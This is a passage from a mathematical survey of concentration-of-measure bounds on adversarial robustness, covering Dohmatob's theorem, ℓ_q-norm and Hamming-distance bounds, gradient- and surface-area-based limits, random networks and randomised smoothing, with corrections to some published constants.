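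T₂ is more useful than T₁ when an input has many independent features. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* (2012) explains that if one feature satisfies T₁(c), then n independent copies satisfy T₁(cn) for distances summed over the features. With T₂ and Euclidean distance, the constant stays at c for any n. *A characterization of dimension free concentration in terms of transportation inequalities* (2008) proves that a distribution's independent copies concentrate at a Gaussian rate that is the same for every n exactly when the distribution satisfies T₂.

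### Dohmatob's theorem

Dohmatob applies the lemma to one true class at a time. Suppose that the inputs of a class satisfy T₂(σ²) and that the classifier mislabels a share err > 0 of them. Define the critical budget

ε* = σ√(2·log(1/err)).

For ε ≥ ε*, the robust accuracy on the class, which is the share of its inputs that the classifier labels correctly and no attacker with budget ε can change, is at most

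exp(−(ε − ε*)² / (2σ²)).

This is the blow-up lemma with the error set as C. For an error rate of 1% and σ = 1, the critical budget is 3.03. Robust accuracy is at most 63% at a budget of 4 and at most 15% at 5. At twice the critical budget, this upper bound equals err, so a classifier that is right on 99% of the class without an attack is right on at most 1% under attack. An error rate ten thousand times lower raises the critical budget only to 5.26. If the class has no errors, the critical budget is infinite.

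The theorem measures distance along the surface on which the data of the class lie, so the attacker never has to produce an input unlike the data. As on the sphere, the same limit then holds for Euclidean distance. Dohmatob extends the result to an attacker who may move the inputs of the class by an average distance of ε, some farther than others. This attacker can do everything that a fixed budget of ε per input allows, so the robust accuracy cannot be higher than under the fixed budget.

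The theorem also bounds the average distance to an error, but the paper prints two different constants, one in its summary and another in the theorem. The tail integral settles which is right. The share of inputs farther than z from an error is at most 1 for z up to ε*, and beyond that it is at most the exponential limit above. Integrating this share over z shows that the average distance is at most

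ε* + ∫₀^∞ exp(−t²/(2σ²)) dt = σ√(2·log(1/err)) + σ√(π/2).

This agrees with the paper's summary, but the theorem omits the 2 under the first root, which makes its bound false for very accurate classifiers. If the data are standard Gaussian and the errors form a half-space of probability 10^{-8}, the average distance to the errors is 5.61, which exceeds the printed bound of 5.55. For an error rate of 1%, the correct bound is 4.29, well above the average distance of 2.33 for a half-space.

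### Which distributions qualify

Four kinds of distribution satisfy T₂ with a known constant.

- **Strongly log-concave densities.** These have the form e^{−V(x)}, where the curvature of V is at least 1/σ² at every point and in every direction. They satisfy T₂(σ²). A Gaussian with unequal variances qualifies, with its largest variance as σ².
- **Uniform distributions on positively curved surfaces.** The relevant quantity is the Ricci curvature, which describes how strongly neighbouring shortest paths bend towards each other. If it is at least R everywhere on a compact surface, then σ = 1/√R. For the unit sphere in 500 dimensions, σ is 0.045. At an error rate of 1%, the average distance to an error is then at most 0.19, about twice the exact limit of 0.10.
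- **Lipschitz images.** If a map with Lipschitz constant L turns a distribution with noise level σ into the data, the data have noise level at most Lσ. Any ν on the data can be traced back to the original distribution without changing its relative entropy, and the map lengthens each move by at most a factor of L. The cube and the images of a smooth generator both qualify for this reason.
- **Bounded changes to these densities.** Suppose one multiplies a strongly log-concave density by a function whose largest value is K times its smallest. According to Dohmatob, σ then grows by at most a factor of K.

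A one-dimensional proof by Talagrand, which Gozlan and Léonard reproduce, shows where the curvature comes in. Let T be the increasing map that carries μ to ν. A change of variables shows that D(ν‖μ) is at least the average, over x drawn from μ, of

V(T(x)) − V(x) − V′(x)(T(x) − x).

This is the height of V at T(x) above its tangent line at x. If the curvature of V is at least 1/σ², the height is at least (T(x) − x)²/(2σ²). The average of (T(x) − x)² is at least W₂², so D(ν‖μ) ≥ W₂²/(2σ²), which is the inequality T₂(σ²).

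The loss of precision in the blow-up lemma is avoidable for strongly log-concave densities on Euclidean space. Luis Caffarelli proved in 2000 that every such density is the image of N(0, σ²I) under a map that never increases distances. The earlier Gaussian bound, with the exact values in the table's first row, therefore applies to all these densities.

According to Dohmatob's abstract, a log-concave density is enough, but the formal condition requires curvature of at least 1/σ². Plain log-concavity means only that V is convex, so its height above the tangent can be zero, in which case the argument gives no bound. The density ½e^{−|x|} on the line is log-concave but fails T₂. The ε-expansion of its negative half misses a share ½e^{−ε} of the data. If T₂(c) held for some c, the blow-up lemma would force this share to fall like exp(−ε²/(2c)), which is much smaller than ½e^{−ε} for large ε.

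According to Yu, a log-concave density satisfies the log-Sobolev inequality, which is stronger than T₂, exactly when the average of exp(λ‖X‖²) is finite for some λ > 0. The uniform distribution on the cube meets this condition because its inputs are bounded, even though its V is flat, but the density ½e^{−|x|} does not, because its tails are too heavy.

Data with heavier tails than a Gaussian can still be concentrated, and the two-step theorem applies to them, but lowering the error rate p then helps the defender more. For the density ½e^{−|x|}, the largest budget that half of the inputs can withstand is 3.9 at p = 0.01 and 13.1 at p = 10^{-6}. For a Gaussian with the same standard deviation, the budgets are 3.3 and 6.7.

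A class with separate clusters does not satisfy T₂(c) for any c. Suppose that half of a class lies in each of two groups separated by a gap of width g, and let ν be the distribution after a small share δ of the probability is moved from one group to the other. The relative entropy is about 2δ², but W₂² is at least δg², because that share has to cross the gap. T₂(c) would require g² ≤ 4cδ, and for any c this fails once δ is small enough. The theorem would therefore not cover a class of photographs that falls into two unconnected types.

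### Simulated data and handwritten digits

Dohmatob tested the prediction of a critical budget on two classifiers. One was a network with hidden layers of 200 and 100 units, trained on two Gaussian classes with 1,000 features (10,000 according to the plot's caption). The other was a small convolutional network for MNIST with 98% accuracy. The attacks limited the largest change to any single feature. In both cases accuracy fell slowly at first, then steeply, and eventually reached chance. On the simulated data, the steep drop came beyond the predicted threshold.

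The results support the theorem only weakly. For this kind of attack, Dohmatob divides the critical budget by √d, which is not valid for every classifier. If the border of the error set is perpendicular to one coordinate axis, changing the other features does not help the attacker, who must change that one feature by the full Euclidean budget. The threshold may still be right for the simulated problem, where all the features are equally informative.

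Dohmatob does not estimate σ on MNIST, so only the shape of the curve can be compared with the theory. Accuracy drops steeply whenever most inputs are at similar distances from the border, and concentration of the data is only one possible reason for that. Dohmatob concludes that the theorem may apply more widely than its proof covers, but that confirming this would need more extensive experiments.

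### Regions of exponentially small probability

Only an exponentially small error rate can keep the relative budget from shrinking, so the tightness of the bounds at such rates matters. *Exact Exponents for Concentration and Isoperimetry in Product Polish Spaces* (Yu, 2022) studies inputs with d independent features and regions of probability e^{−ad} for a fixed rate a. The blow-up lemma relates C to the unreachable region through μ, and this intermediate step usually makes the exponent too small when a is not close to zero.

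Yu's bound compares the two regions directly. In its basic form, it considers pairs of distributions for a single feature, where the first has a relative entropy of at most a and the transport cost between the two exceeds the squared budget per feature. The smallest relative entropy that the second can have is the rate at which the unreachable share decays with d. Yu then makes this rate a convex function and proves that the result is asymptotically exact when each feature's values lie within a bounded distance of one another. For Gaussian features, the blow-up lemma already has the right exponent, because √(2·log(1/p)) and −Φ^{-1}(p) agree to leading order for small p.

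The improvement is likely to be small at measurable error rates. With 784 features, an error rate of 4 in 10,000 corresponds to a = 0.01, and the older and newer bounds nearly coincide as a approaches zero.

Yu's later paper on large deviations shows that such tiny regions grow at their borders by at least about √d·Λ(a) times their own probability per unit of budget, where Λ depends on the distribution. For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, Λ(a) = √(2a)/σ. For the cube, Λ(a) is at least 1.9·e^a once a is at least ½, and Yu conjectures that it approaches 2.07·e^a for large a. At a = 3, Λ(a) is at least 38 for the cube, compared with 8.5 for a Gaussian of the same variance. Integrating such growth rates gives bounds on C^ε, and *On cost-induced Santaló-type inequalities in Polish measure spaces* (2026) notes that border growth and expansion are equivalent in this sense.

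For the cube, the general method sometimes gives a better bound than mapping Gaussian data. The map gives T₂(1/(2π)), but Yu reports that the best constant is 1/π², about a third smaller. The mapping bound is still better for p = 0.01. For p = 10^{-20}, it guarantees that half of the cube lies within 3.70 of the region, and the blow-up lemma with the best constant reduces this distance to 3.43.

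## How the choice of norm changes the bounds

The bounds so far limit the Euclidean length of a perturbation. Many attacks on image classifiers limit the largest change to any single pixel instead. Both measures belong to the family of ℓ_q norms,

‖v‖_q = (|v₁|^q + ... + |v_d|^q)^{1/q}.

For q = 1, the norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and for q = 2, it is the Euclidean length. As q grows to infinity, the norm approaches the largest absolute change, which is the maximum norm (q = ∞).

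### The Gaussian bound in every norm

Let the data follow N(0, I), and let C be the half-space of points with w·x ≤ Φ^{-1}(p), where w has Euclidean length 1. An attacker can move x by at most ε in the chosen norm and wants to lower w·x as much as possible. Under the maximum norm, the best attack moves every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers w·x by ε(|w₁| + ... + |w_d|). Under the ℓ₁ norm, the best attack moves only the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, which lowers w·x by ε times that absolute weight.

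Hölder's inequality covers the general case. The largest possible reduction is ε‖w‖_r, where 1/q + 1/r = 1, and ‖·‖_r is called the dual norm. Therefore

μ(C^ε) = Φ(Φ^{-1}(p) + ε‖w‖_r).

The defender wants the direction w with the smallest dual norm.

- For q ≥ 2, r is at most 2, so ‖w‖_r is at least ‖w‖₂ = 1. A border perpendicular to one coordinate axis attains this minimum, and the border shifts by ε.
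- For q < 2, r is above 2, and ‖w‖_r is smallest when all the weights have equal size. The border then shifts by ε·d^{1/2−1/q}, which is ε/√d for q = 1.

No region of the same Gaussian measure expands less than the best half-space. For q ≥ 2, a vector's ℓ_q norm never exceeds its Euclidean length, so the ℓ_q ball of radius ε contains the Euclidean ball of radius ε. The ℓ_q expansion of any region therefore contains its Euclidean expansion, and the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees a shift of at least ε. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) proves the bound for q ≥ 2 this way. For q < 2, the ℓ_q ball of radius ε contains the Euclidean ball of radius ε·d^{1/2−1/q}, so the same argument guarantees a shift of at least ε·d^{1/2−1/q}, which the evenly weighted half-space attains.

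The table shows the budget that brings half of the data within reach of a half-space containing 1% of the data, for d = 784. The larger of the two budgets in each row is enough for every region of that probability. The last two columns divide it by the typical size of an input in the same norm.

| Norm | Border across one coordinate | Border with equal weights | Typical size of an input | Sufficient budget / typical size | The same for d = 150,528 |
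|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ | 2.33 | 65 | 626 | 10% | 0.75% |
| ℓ₂ | 2.33 | 2.33 | 28 | 8.3% | 0.60% |
| ℓ₄ | 2.33 | 0.44 | 7.0 | 33% | 9.0% |
| Maximum | 2.33 | 0.083 | 3.3 | 70% | 51% |

The relative budget shrinks like 1/√d for q ≤ 2 and like d^{−1/q} for larger finite q. In the maximum norm it shrinks only like 1/√(log d), because the largest of d normal values grows very slowly with d.

A maximum-norm budget of 2.33 lets the attacker change every coordinate by up to 2.33 standard deviations, which is enough to make about 90% of an input's coordinates equal to those of an unrelated input. The guarantee is weak because it must also cover regions such as the one where x₁ exceeds 2.33, where changing the other 783 coordinates doesn't help. Most half-spaces are far easier to reach. For a border in a random direction, the sum of the absolute weights is about √(2d/π), or 22, and a change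 of 0.10 per coordinate is enough to reach half of the data.

### Correlated coordinates

For a Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, Prescott and colleagues replace the shift ε with ε/‖Σ^{1/2}‖_q. The denominator is the largest factor by which Σ^{1/2} can multiply a vector's ℓ_q norm. They note that this factor is NP-hard to approximate in general, so it is hard to tell whether any region attains the bound.

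In the maximum norm, a small change to the proof gives the exact answer. Let s be the largest standard deviation of any single coordinate. The j-th row of Σ^{1/2} has Euclidean length equal to the standard deviation of coordinate j, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality Σ^{1/2} turns a vector of Euclidean length t into one whose entries are all at most st. The argument used earlier for unequal variances then gives

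μ(C^ε) ≥ Φ(Φ^{-1}(p) + ε/s).

A half-space with its border across the most variable coordinate attains this bound. Correlations between coordinates do not matter.

The improvement can be large. Suppose 784 coordinates each have variance 1 and every pair has correlation 0.5. For p = 0.05 and ε = 1, Prescott and colleagues' formula guarantees an expansion of 5.5%, while the exact minimum is 26%.

Even the exact minimum is modest for the perturbation sizes common in image experiments. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the most variable pixel has a standard deviation of 0.25, a change of 8/255 per pixel is about an eighth of a standard deviation. For Gaussian data with these values, the theorem guarantees only that a classifier with a 5% error rate has an adversarial error of at least 6.4%.

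### The cube in other norms

The map from Gaussian data to the cube acts on each coordinate separately and shrinks every difference by a factor of at least √(2π). It therefore shortens perturbations in every norm, and the cube bound changes in the same way as the Gaussian one. Shafahi and colleagues prove that

vol(C^ε) ≥ Φ(Φ^{-1}(vol C) + √(2π)·s),

where s = ε for q ≥ 2 and s = ε·d^{1/2−1/q} for q < 2. Putting s in place of ε in the Euclidean theorem, with its exponent corrected, gives the guarantee for a class with density factor U_c:

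1 − U_c · exp(−πs²) / (2πs).

In 3,072 dimensions, an ℓ₁ budget of 55 corresponds to s = 1, so the guarantee is the same as for a Euclidean budget of 1. Two random points are about 1,024 apart in the ℓ₁ norm, so the budget is again about a twentieth of a typical distance. In the maximum norm, s = 1 means a budget of 1, which lets an attacker turn any image into any other.

In the maximum norm, only budgets below 1 matter, and the guarantee for them disappears once U_c exceeds about 145. Eight independent pixels that each use only half of their range are enough to push U_c past this value, since 2⁸ = 256.

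Shafahi and colleagues concluded that a better proof could not strengthen the maximum-norm result by much, because some sets have expansions that nearly match the bound. One example is a slab that fills half of the cube against one face. Its maximum-norm expansion has volume 0.5 + ε, because only the coordinate perpendicular to the slab matters. At ε = 0.1, the volume is 60% and the bound is 59.9%. At ε = 8/255, both are 53.1%.

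The guarantee is stronger for a class with a small decision region. Shafahi and colleagues point out that at least one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes must occupy no more than a thousandth of the cube. If a class is uniform over a region of exactly that volume and the classifier labels the region correctly, the density factor is 1,000, but the expansion starts from 99.9% of the cube instead of half. At least 23% of the class is then vulnerable to a change of 8/255 per pixel, and at least 58% to a change of 0.1.

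They also observe that maximum-norm guarantees are much stronger on the sphere than on the cube. Most of this difference comes from the units used to measure the budget. On the unit sphere in 500 dimensions, each coordinate has a standard deviation of only 0.045, and the largest coordinate of a typical point is about 0.14. The budget of 0.2 in the earlier example is larger than any coordinate of such a point. If we measure the budget in standard deviations of a single coordinate, the guaranteed shift per unit of budget is about 0.72 on the cube and about 1 on the sphere.

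### Changing only a few pixels

A sparse attack may change a limited number of pixels by any amount, so its budget is a Hamming distance, the number of coordinates in which two inputs differ. The ℓ_q bounds do not help here because the factor d^{1/2−1/q} tends to zero as q approaches zero.

Shafahi and colleagues adapt a proof by Talagrand that adds one coordinate at a time. Let h(x) be the number of changes needed to move x into C. When a new coordinate is added, the attacker can keep its value and look for a point of C that shares it. Alternatively, the attacker can spend one change on it and choose whichever value suits the remaining coordinates best. Taking the cheaper option at each step leads to a bound on the average of exp(t·h(X)), which is at most exp(dt²/4)/μ(C) for every t > 0. By Markov's inequality, the share of inputs that need more than b changes is therefore at most exp(dt²/4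 − tb)/μ(C). Choosing t = 2b/d gives

μ(C^b) ≥ 1 − exp(−b²/d) / μ(C).

For a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, the target region has volume at least one half. An attacker who changes at most ε pixels therefore succeeds, or finds the input already misclassified, with probability at least

1 − 2U_c · exp(−ε²/d).

If a class is uniform over the cube and d = 784, changing 54 pixels is enough to fool the classifier on 95% of its inputs. If each pixel of the class is instead uniform over half of its range, U_c is 2^784 and the guarantee becomes positive only when the attacker can change at least 654 pixels. If each pixel uses less than 1/e of its range, or 37%, the formula gives no guarantee even when the attacker can change every pixel.

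Mahloujifar and colleagues use the Hamming inequality for every product distribution, meaning any distribution whose coordinates are independent. The coordinates need not be uniform or have the same distribution. This general result follows from the case of the uniform distribution on the cube, because applying a suitable function to each coordinate of a uniform point produces any other product distribution, and changing one coordinate of the original point changes at most one coordinate of the result.

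For a classifier with a 1% error rate on images of 784 independent pixels, at least half of all inputs are within b pixel changes of an error if exp(−b²/784)/0.01 is at most one half, which requires b = 65. For 95% of inputs, 78 changes are enough, about a tenth of the image. The required number of changes grows like √d, where d is the number of pixels, so its share of the image shrinks like 1/√d. In colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, each pixel can count as one coordinate even if its three colour values depend on one another. If the 50,176 pixels are independent, 618 changes, or 1.2% of the image, are enough for 95% of inputs.

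The average number of changes satisfies a tighter bound. A single change to the input alters the Hamming distance to the error set by at most one. Let a be the mean of this distance. By McDiarmid's inequality, the probability that the distance is at least a below its mean is at most exp(−2a²/d). Inputs in the error set are at distance zero, which is exactly a below the mean, so p ≤ exp(−2a²/d). The mean is therefore at most √(d·log(1/p)/2), or 42 pixels in the example with an error rate of 1%.

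To see how much slack remains, suppose each of the 784 pixels is black or white with equal probability. Images with at least 425 white pixels make up about 1% of the data. Lawrence Harper proved in 1966 that no set of this size has a smaller Hamming expansion. A typical image has 392 white pixels, so it is 33 changes away from the set, about half of the 65 that the general inequality allows.

The counts above depend on the pixels being independent. If every image is entirely black or entirely white, and the classifier makes errors only on the white ones, the attacker has to change all 784 pixels of a black image, however often errors occur. Neighbouring pixels in real images are strongly correlated, so the counts do not apply to real images.

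Budgets in different norms are also hard to compare by how visible their changes are. In Shafahi and colleagues' example photograph of an ox, a maximum-norm attack visibly distorted the smooth sky, while a sparse attack's changes were hard to see in the grass.

### Dohmatob's per-feature claim

Dohmatob's critical budget for maximum-norm attacks is the Euclidean one divided by √d. According to the paper's introduction, an attacker can fool every classifier with high probability by changing each feature by no more than about

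σ·√(2·log(1/err)/d),

where err is again the error rate on the class. If this were true, the maximum-norm budget would shrink as fast as the relative Euclidean one, whereas the exact Gaussian bound does not shrink with d at all.

The formal version is a corollary for data in flat space, which multiplies the critical budget by d^{1/q−1/2} for every ℓ_q norm. Its proof relies on the comparison

‖x‖₂ ≤ d^{1/2−1/q}·‖x‖_q,

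and infers that the ℓ_q expansion by ε contains the Euclidean expansion by ε·d^{1/2−1/q}.

For q > 2, the comparison is true, but the proof uses it in the wrong direction. In the maximum norm, the comparison means that a perturbation changing each feature by at most ε has Euclidean length at most ε√d. The proof requires the converse, that every perturbation of Euclidean length ε√d changes each feature by at most ε. This is false, because a perturbation can put its whole length into one feature. For q < 2, the printed comparison is false, as a vector with a single non-zero entry shows, but the inclusion is correct because the opposite comparison holds. The corollary is therefore valid only for q ≤ 2.

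The stated critical budget can be far too small, as a Gaussian example shows. Let a class follow N(0, I) with d = 784, and let the classifier mislabel exactly the inputs with x₁ above 2.33, so that err is 1%. The stated critical budget is then 3.03/28, or 0.108 per feature. By the corollary, an attacker with twice this budget can fool the classifier on at least 99% of the class. In fact, the attacker can raise x₁ by only about 0.22, which is enough only for inputs with x₁ above 2.11, or 1.7% of the class. To fool the classifier on half of the class, the attacker needs a budget of 2.33, more than 21 times the stated critical value.

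The corollary's bound on the average distance fails in the same way. With the missing factor of 2 restored, it implies that the average maximum-norm distance to an error is at most 0.15 in this example, but the true average is 2.33.

Prescott and colleagues' experiments on simulated data also contradict the corollary. They drew 30,000 samples from N(0, I) in 784 dimensions and searched for a half-space that contains 5% of the data and has a small maximum-norm expansion. At ε = 1, the expansions of the best half-spaces they found contained 26.4% of the test data on average, close to the exact minimum of 25.95%. This ε is more than 11 times Dohmatob's critical value for an error rate of 5%, and according to the corollary, fewer than one input in 10^{141} would lie outside the expansion.

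The claim does fit classifiers that spread their decision over many features. Suppose the error region is a half-space of probability 0.01 whose border has equal weights on k of the 784 features and zero weight on the rest. The budget is again twice the stated critical value.

| Features used, k | Inputs within reach of an error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 44% |
| 784 | 99.99% |

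Dohmatob's motivating example, a problem from Tsipras and colleagues, belongs in the last row. One feature agrees with the label 70% of the time, and each of the others is only weakly related to the label. A linear classifier that averages only the weakly related features can be almost perfectly accurate, but an attacker can defeat it by changing each feature by an amount on the order of 1/√d. A border in a random direction also roughly fits the claim, with a reach of about 99.4% at the same budget.

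The claim holds for curved borders, up to a factor K, if the shortest perturbation from a typical input to an error changes no feature by more than K times the root-mean-square change. The Euclidean theorem limits the length of this perturbation, and the condition then limits the change in each feature. Without such a condition, the valid critical budget in the maximum norm is σ·√(2·log(1/err)), with no division by √d, which for 784 features is 28 times the stated budget.

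## Bounds that use the shape of the region or the classifier's gradient

A region's probability alone gives no upper bound on its fooling rate, because the region may consist of thin stripes. Suppose the data follow N(0, I) and C consists of stripes perpendicular to the first axis, each τ/100 wide and starting τ apart. For τ up to 1, the stripes hold almost exactly 1% of the data. The gaps between them are 0.99τ wide, so every input lies within 0.495τ of a stripe, and an attack with budget τ/2 succeeds on all of them. With τ = 0.02, the fooling rate at ε = 0.01 is 100%. A half-space that also holds 1% of the data has a fooling rate of 0.03% at that budget.

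One way to exclude such regions is to limit how fast the classifier's score can change. Another is to restrict the shape of the region directly.

### Two bounds from the score

Let f be a continuous score that is positive on C' and zero or negative on C. Suppose first that f is Lipschitz with constant L. A move of length ε lowers the score by at most Lε, so an attacker cannot reach C from an input with a higher score than that. Therefore

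FR(ε) ≤ P(f(X) ≤ Lε given X in C').

For a bound in the other direction, the score must fall quickly enough along some path. Suppose that its gradient, the vector of its slopes in each coordinate, has length at least β at every point of C'. An attacker who always moves straight against the gradient lowers the score by at least β per unit of distance, and so reaches C after travelling at most f(x)/β. This gives a theorem of Dohmatob and colleagues:

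FR(ε) ≥ P(f(X) ≤ βε given X in C').

Both bounds hold for any data distribution. Multiplying the score by ten changes neither, because L and β grow by the same factor. If β = L, as for a linear score, the two bounds are equal.

On the stripes with τ = 0.02, the upper bound gives no guarantee at ε = 0.01. A score that is zero on the stripes and 1 halfway between them must have a Lipschitz constant L of at least 101, so Lε is above 1, the highest score in the gap.

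A wavy border shows how close the bounds can be. Let the data be standard Gaussian and let f(x) = x₁ + ½ sin x₂. Since f(−x) = −f(x), the region C holds half of the data. The gradient has first entry 1, second entry ½ cos x₂ and zeros elsewhere, so its length lies between β = 1 and L = √1.25, or 1.118. The score's distribution then gives these values:

| Budget | Lower bound from β | Gaussian minimum for any region with p = ½ | Upper bound from L |
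|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 7.6% | 8.0% | 8.4% |
| ε = 1 | 66% | 68% | 71% |
| ε = 2 | 94% | 95% | 97% |

The true fooling rate lies between the last two columns. At a budget of 0.1, at least 91% of the inputs outside C are safe from every attack. No isoperimetric inequality could establish this. The bound from β is slightly weaker than the Gaussian minimum here, but it does not require Gaussian data.

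For a neural network, L may be very large because of a few steep places, and β may be zero because of a few flat ones. Dohmatob and colleagues therefore also work with the margin m(x) = f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖, the distance at which the score would reach zero if it kept falling at its current rate. If f is convex, it never falls below its tangent, so the true distance to C is at least m(x), and

FR(ε) ≤ P(m(X) ≤ ε given X in C').

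The margin can underestimate the distance. For a ball of radius r with score (‖x‖² − r²)/2, a point at distance 2r from the centre has margin 0.75r but is r away from the ball.

A lower bound of the same form requires a gradient that changes slowly. Suppose the gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance, and its length is at least β on all but a fraction γ of the inputs outside C. Then for budgets up to β/M, the fooling rate is at least P(m(X) ≤ ε/2 given X in C') − γ. The factor of ½ allows for the gradient getting shorter between the input and the border.

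### Networks with random weights

The lower bound applies to untrained neural networks. As in the earlier linear example, a flat border through the origin typically lies only about ‖x‖/√d from an input x.

Deep networks with random weights behave in much the same way if they use ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero. Dohmatob and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, with high probability over the weights, the score of such a network is at most of order ‖x‖/√d while the norm of its gradient stays above a fixed constant. A perturbation about √d times smaller than the input is therefore enough to fool the network. For an ImageNet input, this is of the order of 0.3% of the input's length.

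*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) traces how researchers weakened the assumptions needed to prove that random networks have adversarial examples. Daniely and Shacham proved this in 2020 for networks of fixed depth whose layers become narrower, and showed that gradient descent with small steps finds the perturbation. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri then allowed most combinations of widths and showed that one gradient step is enough. Montanari and Wu removed the width restriction.

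Daniely extends the result to convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at each position in the input. His proof applies isoperimetry to the set of rotations instead of to the data. The input has n positions with d numbers at each, and a rotation acts on the d numbers in the same way at every position.

1. Many standard ways of drawing random weights favour no direction, so rotating the input of a random network gives another random network with the same distribution. Testing a fixed input on a random network is therefore equivalent to testing a randomly rotated copy of the input on a fixed network.
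2. If a set contains a share q of all rotations, its ε-expansion misses at most a share exp(−(d − 2)ε²q²/8). The distance between two rotations here is the square root of the sum of squared differences between their matrix entries.
3. Applying the rotations to the input x turns them into rotated copies of x. This map stretches distances by at most s(x), the spectral norm of the matrix whose columns are the positions of x. The inequality carries over to the rotated copies, as it did for smooth generators.
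4. Suppose that every activation is an odd function, so that the network's score satisfies f(−x) = −f(x). For even d, multiplying by −1 is itself a rotation, so positive and negative scores each cover half of the rotated copies.
5. Nearly all the copies therefore lie within a short distance of both signs, and a random copy almost certainly does.

With probability at least 1 − 2exp(−t²/32), either the score at x is zero or some perturbation of length t·s(x)/√(d − 2) changes the score's sign. For t = 12, this probability is at least 97.8%. A fully connected network has a single position, so s(x) equals ‖x‖, and with t = 12 and d = 150,528 the perturbation is at most 3.1% of the input's length.

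ReLU is not an odd function, so step 4 needs another argument. Daniely takes about √(log d) random rotated copies of the input and shows that the hidden layers keep them apart. A random output layer then almost certainly gives a positive score to one copy and a negative score to another, which implies that each sign covers at least a share 1/log d of all copies. This argument weakens the bound by introducing a factor of 1/log²d in the exponent. It also requires a fixed depth and enough channels in every layer.

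The number d in this theorem counts the values at one position, not in the whole image. For an ordinary colour photograph, d is 3 and the bound gives no information. If the first layer divides the image into separate patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each patch can count as one position, and d becomes 768. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the guaranteed perturbation is between 3% and 43% of the image's length, depending on how much the patches resemble one another.

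Daniely's proof does not provide a method for finding the perturbation. The random-weight results also do not establish how training affects the distances. Dohmatob and colleagues extend their bounds to two-layer networks in the "lazy regime", where the weights stay close to their initial values, but say they cannot yet do so for fully trained networks.

### Gaussian surface area

The second way to exclude the stripes is to limit the size of the region's border. For standard Gaussian data, the Gaussian surface area of C is the rate at which μ(C^ε) grows at ε = 0. It is like ordinary surface area, except that parts of the border far from the data add little to it. A flat border can be infinitely long but has a Gaussian surface area of at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

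Half-spaces again have the smallest area for their probability. How large the area can become depends on the kind of region:

- **Polynomial regions.** Daniel Kane proved that the region where a polynomial of degree k is zero or negative has a surface area of at most k/√(2π), in any dimension.
- **Convex regions.** As Jog (2020), in *Reverse Euclidean and Gaussian isoperimetric inequalities for parallel sets with applications*, recounts, Keith Ball proved a limit of 4d^{1/4}, and Fedor Nazarov constructed convex sets that come within a constant factor of it. For d = 784, the limit is 21. According to Nayar (2021), in *Reverse isoperimetric inequalities for parallel sets*, Nazarov's sets have an area of at least 0.28·d^{1/4}, which is 1.5.

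The product x₁x₂···x_k attains Kane's limit. Its border consists of k perpendicular hyperplanes through the origin, each with area 0.40. An attacker only has to change the sign of one factor, so the distance from an input to the border is the smallest of the k absolute values. For k = 100 and ε = 0.01, the fooling rate is 55%, compared with 0.8% for a half-space, which also has probability one half.

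For a convex region, the surface area also limits the fooling rate at larger budgets. The expansion of a convex set is convex, so its growth rate never exceeds 4d^{1/4}, and adding up the growth gives

FR(ε) ≤ 4d^{1/4}·ε/(1 − p).

With d = 784 and p = ½, this bound limits the fooling rate to at most 4.2% at ε = 0.001 and 42% at ε = 0.01. Above ε = 0.024, the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

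For most other regions, a small surface area at ε = 0 is not enough to bound the fooling rate at larger ε. A single point in the plane has no surface area, yet its expansion eventually covers almost all the data. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) therefore uses a condition that covers every distance. A classifier has boundary ratio K if, for every r > 0, at most a share Kr of the data lies within r of the border. This gives FR(ε) ≤ Kε/(1 − p).

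Up to constant factors, they list K as bounded for balls and at most √(log m) for an intersection or union of m half-spaces. If a region combines m half-spaces in an arbitrary way, K may grow like m, and for convex sets in general the limit is again d^{1/4}. A union of half-spaces is thus much safer than one would expect from its number of pieces, since √(log m) is only 2.6 for 1000 half-spaces.

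### Regions with no thin parts

Jog studied a condition that limits how thin the stripes can be. The condition is that C is itself the r-expansion of some set, meaning a union of balls of radius r. Such a region can have any number of pieces and a complicated outline, but no part of it is narrower than 2r. Jog proved that its Gaussian surface area is at most max(C_d, C_d/r), where the constant C_d grows exponentially with the dimension. He calls this a reverse isoperimetric inequality because it bounds the surface area from above.

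Nayar found a short proof of a much better bound. It starts from ordinary volume. Let C = A + rB, where A is a bounded set and B is again the unit ball. Shrinking this set by a factor of r gives A/r + B, which has volume vol(C)/r^d. An existing theorem implies that this volume cannot increase as r grows, because A/r becomes smaller. Expanding C by ε changes r to r + ε, so

vol(C^ε) ≤ (1 + ε/r)^d · vol(C).

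Equality holds for a single ball. In 784 dimensions, expanding a region by 0.001r multiplies its volume by at most 2.2, and expanding it by 0.01r multiplies it by at most 2,400.

To obtain the Gaussian version, Nayar writes the Gaussian probability as a weighted average of volumes inside balls of different sizes. The surface area is then at most

18d · max(√d, 1/r).

The expansion of C is also a union of balls of radius r, so the same limit applies at every budget. FR(ε) is therefore at most this limit times ε/(1 − p). For d = 784 and any r above 1/28, the limit is about 395,000, so the bound on FR(ε) is uninformative at budgets above 0.0000025. Jog's original constant for this dimension has more than 800 digits.

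The true maximum is unknown, but it must grow with d. Everything outside an open convex set is a union of balls of any chosen radius, so Nazarov's example gives an area of at least 0.28·d^{1/4}. Nayar's limit is larger than this by a factor of order d^{5/4}. Until someone narrows this gap, a minimum thickness by itself gives no useful guarantee for images.

### Randomised smoothing

A defender can also change the classifier so that its score has a known Lipschitz constant. Randomised smoothing does this by adding Gaussian noise to the input many times, classifying each noisy copy, and returning the most common label. Let the noise follow N(0, σ²I), and let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy of x gets label A. If p_A is above one half, no perturbation shorter than

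σΦ^{-1}(p_A)

can change the smoothed classifier's label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this in 2019. The distance is the certified radius of x.

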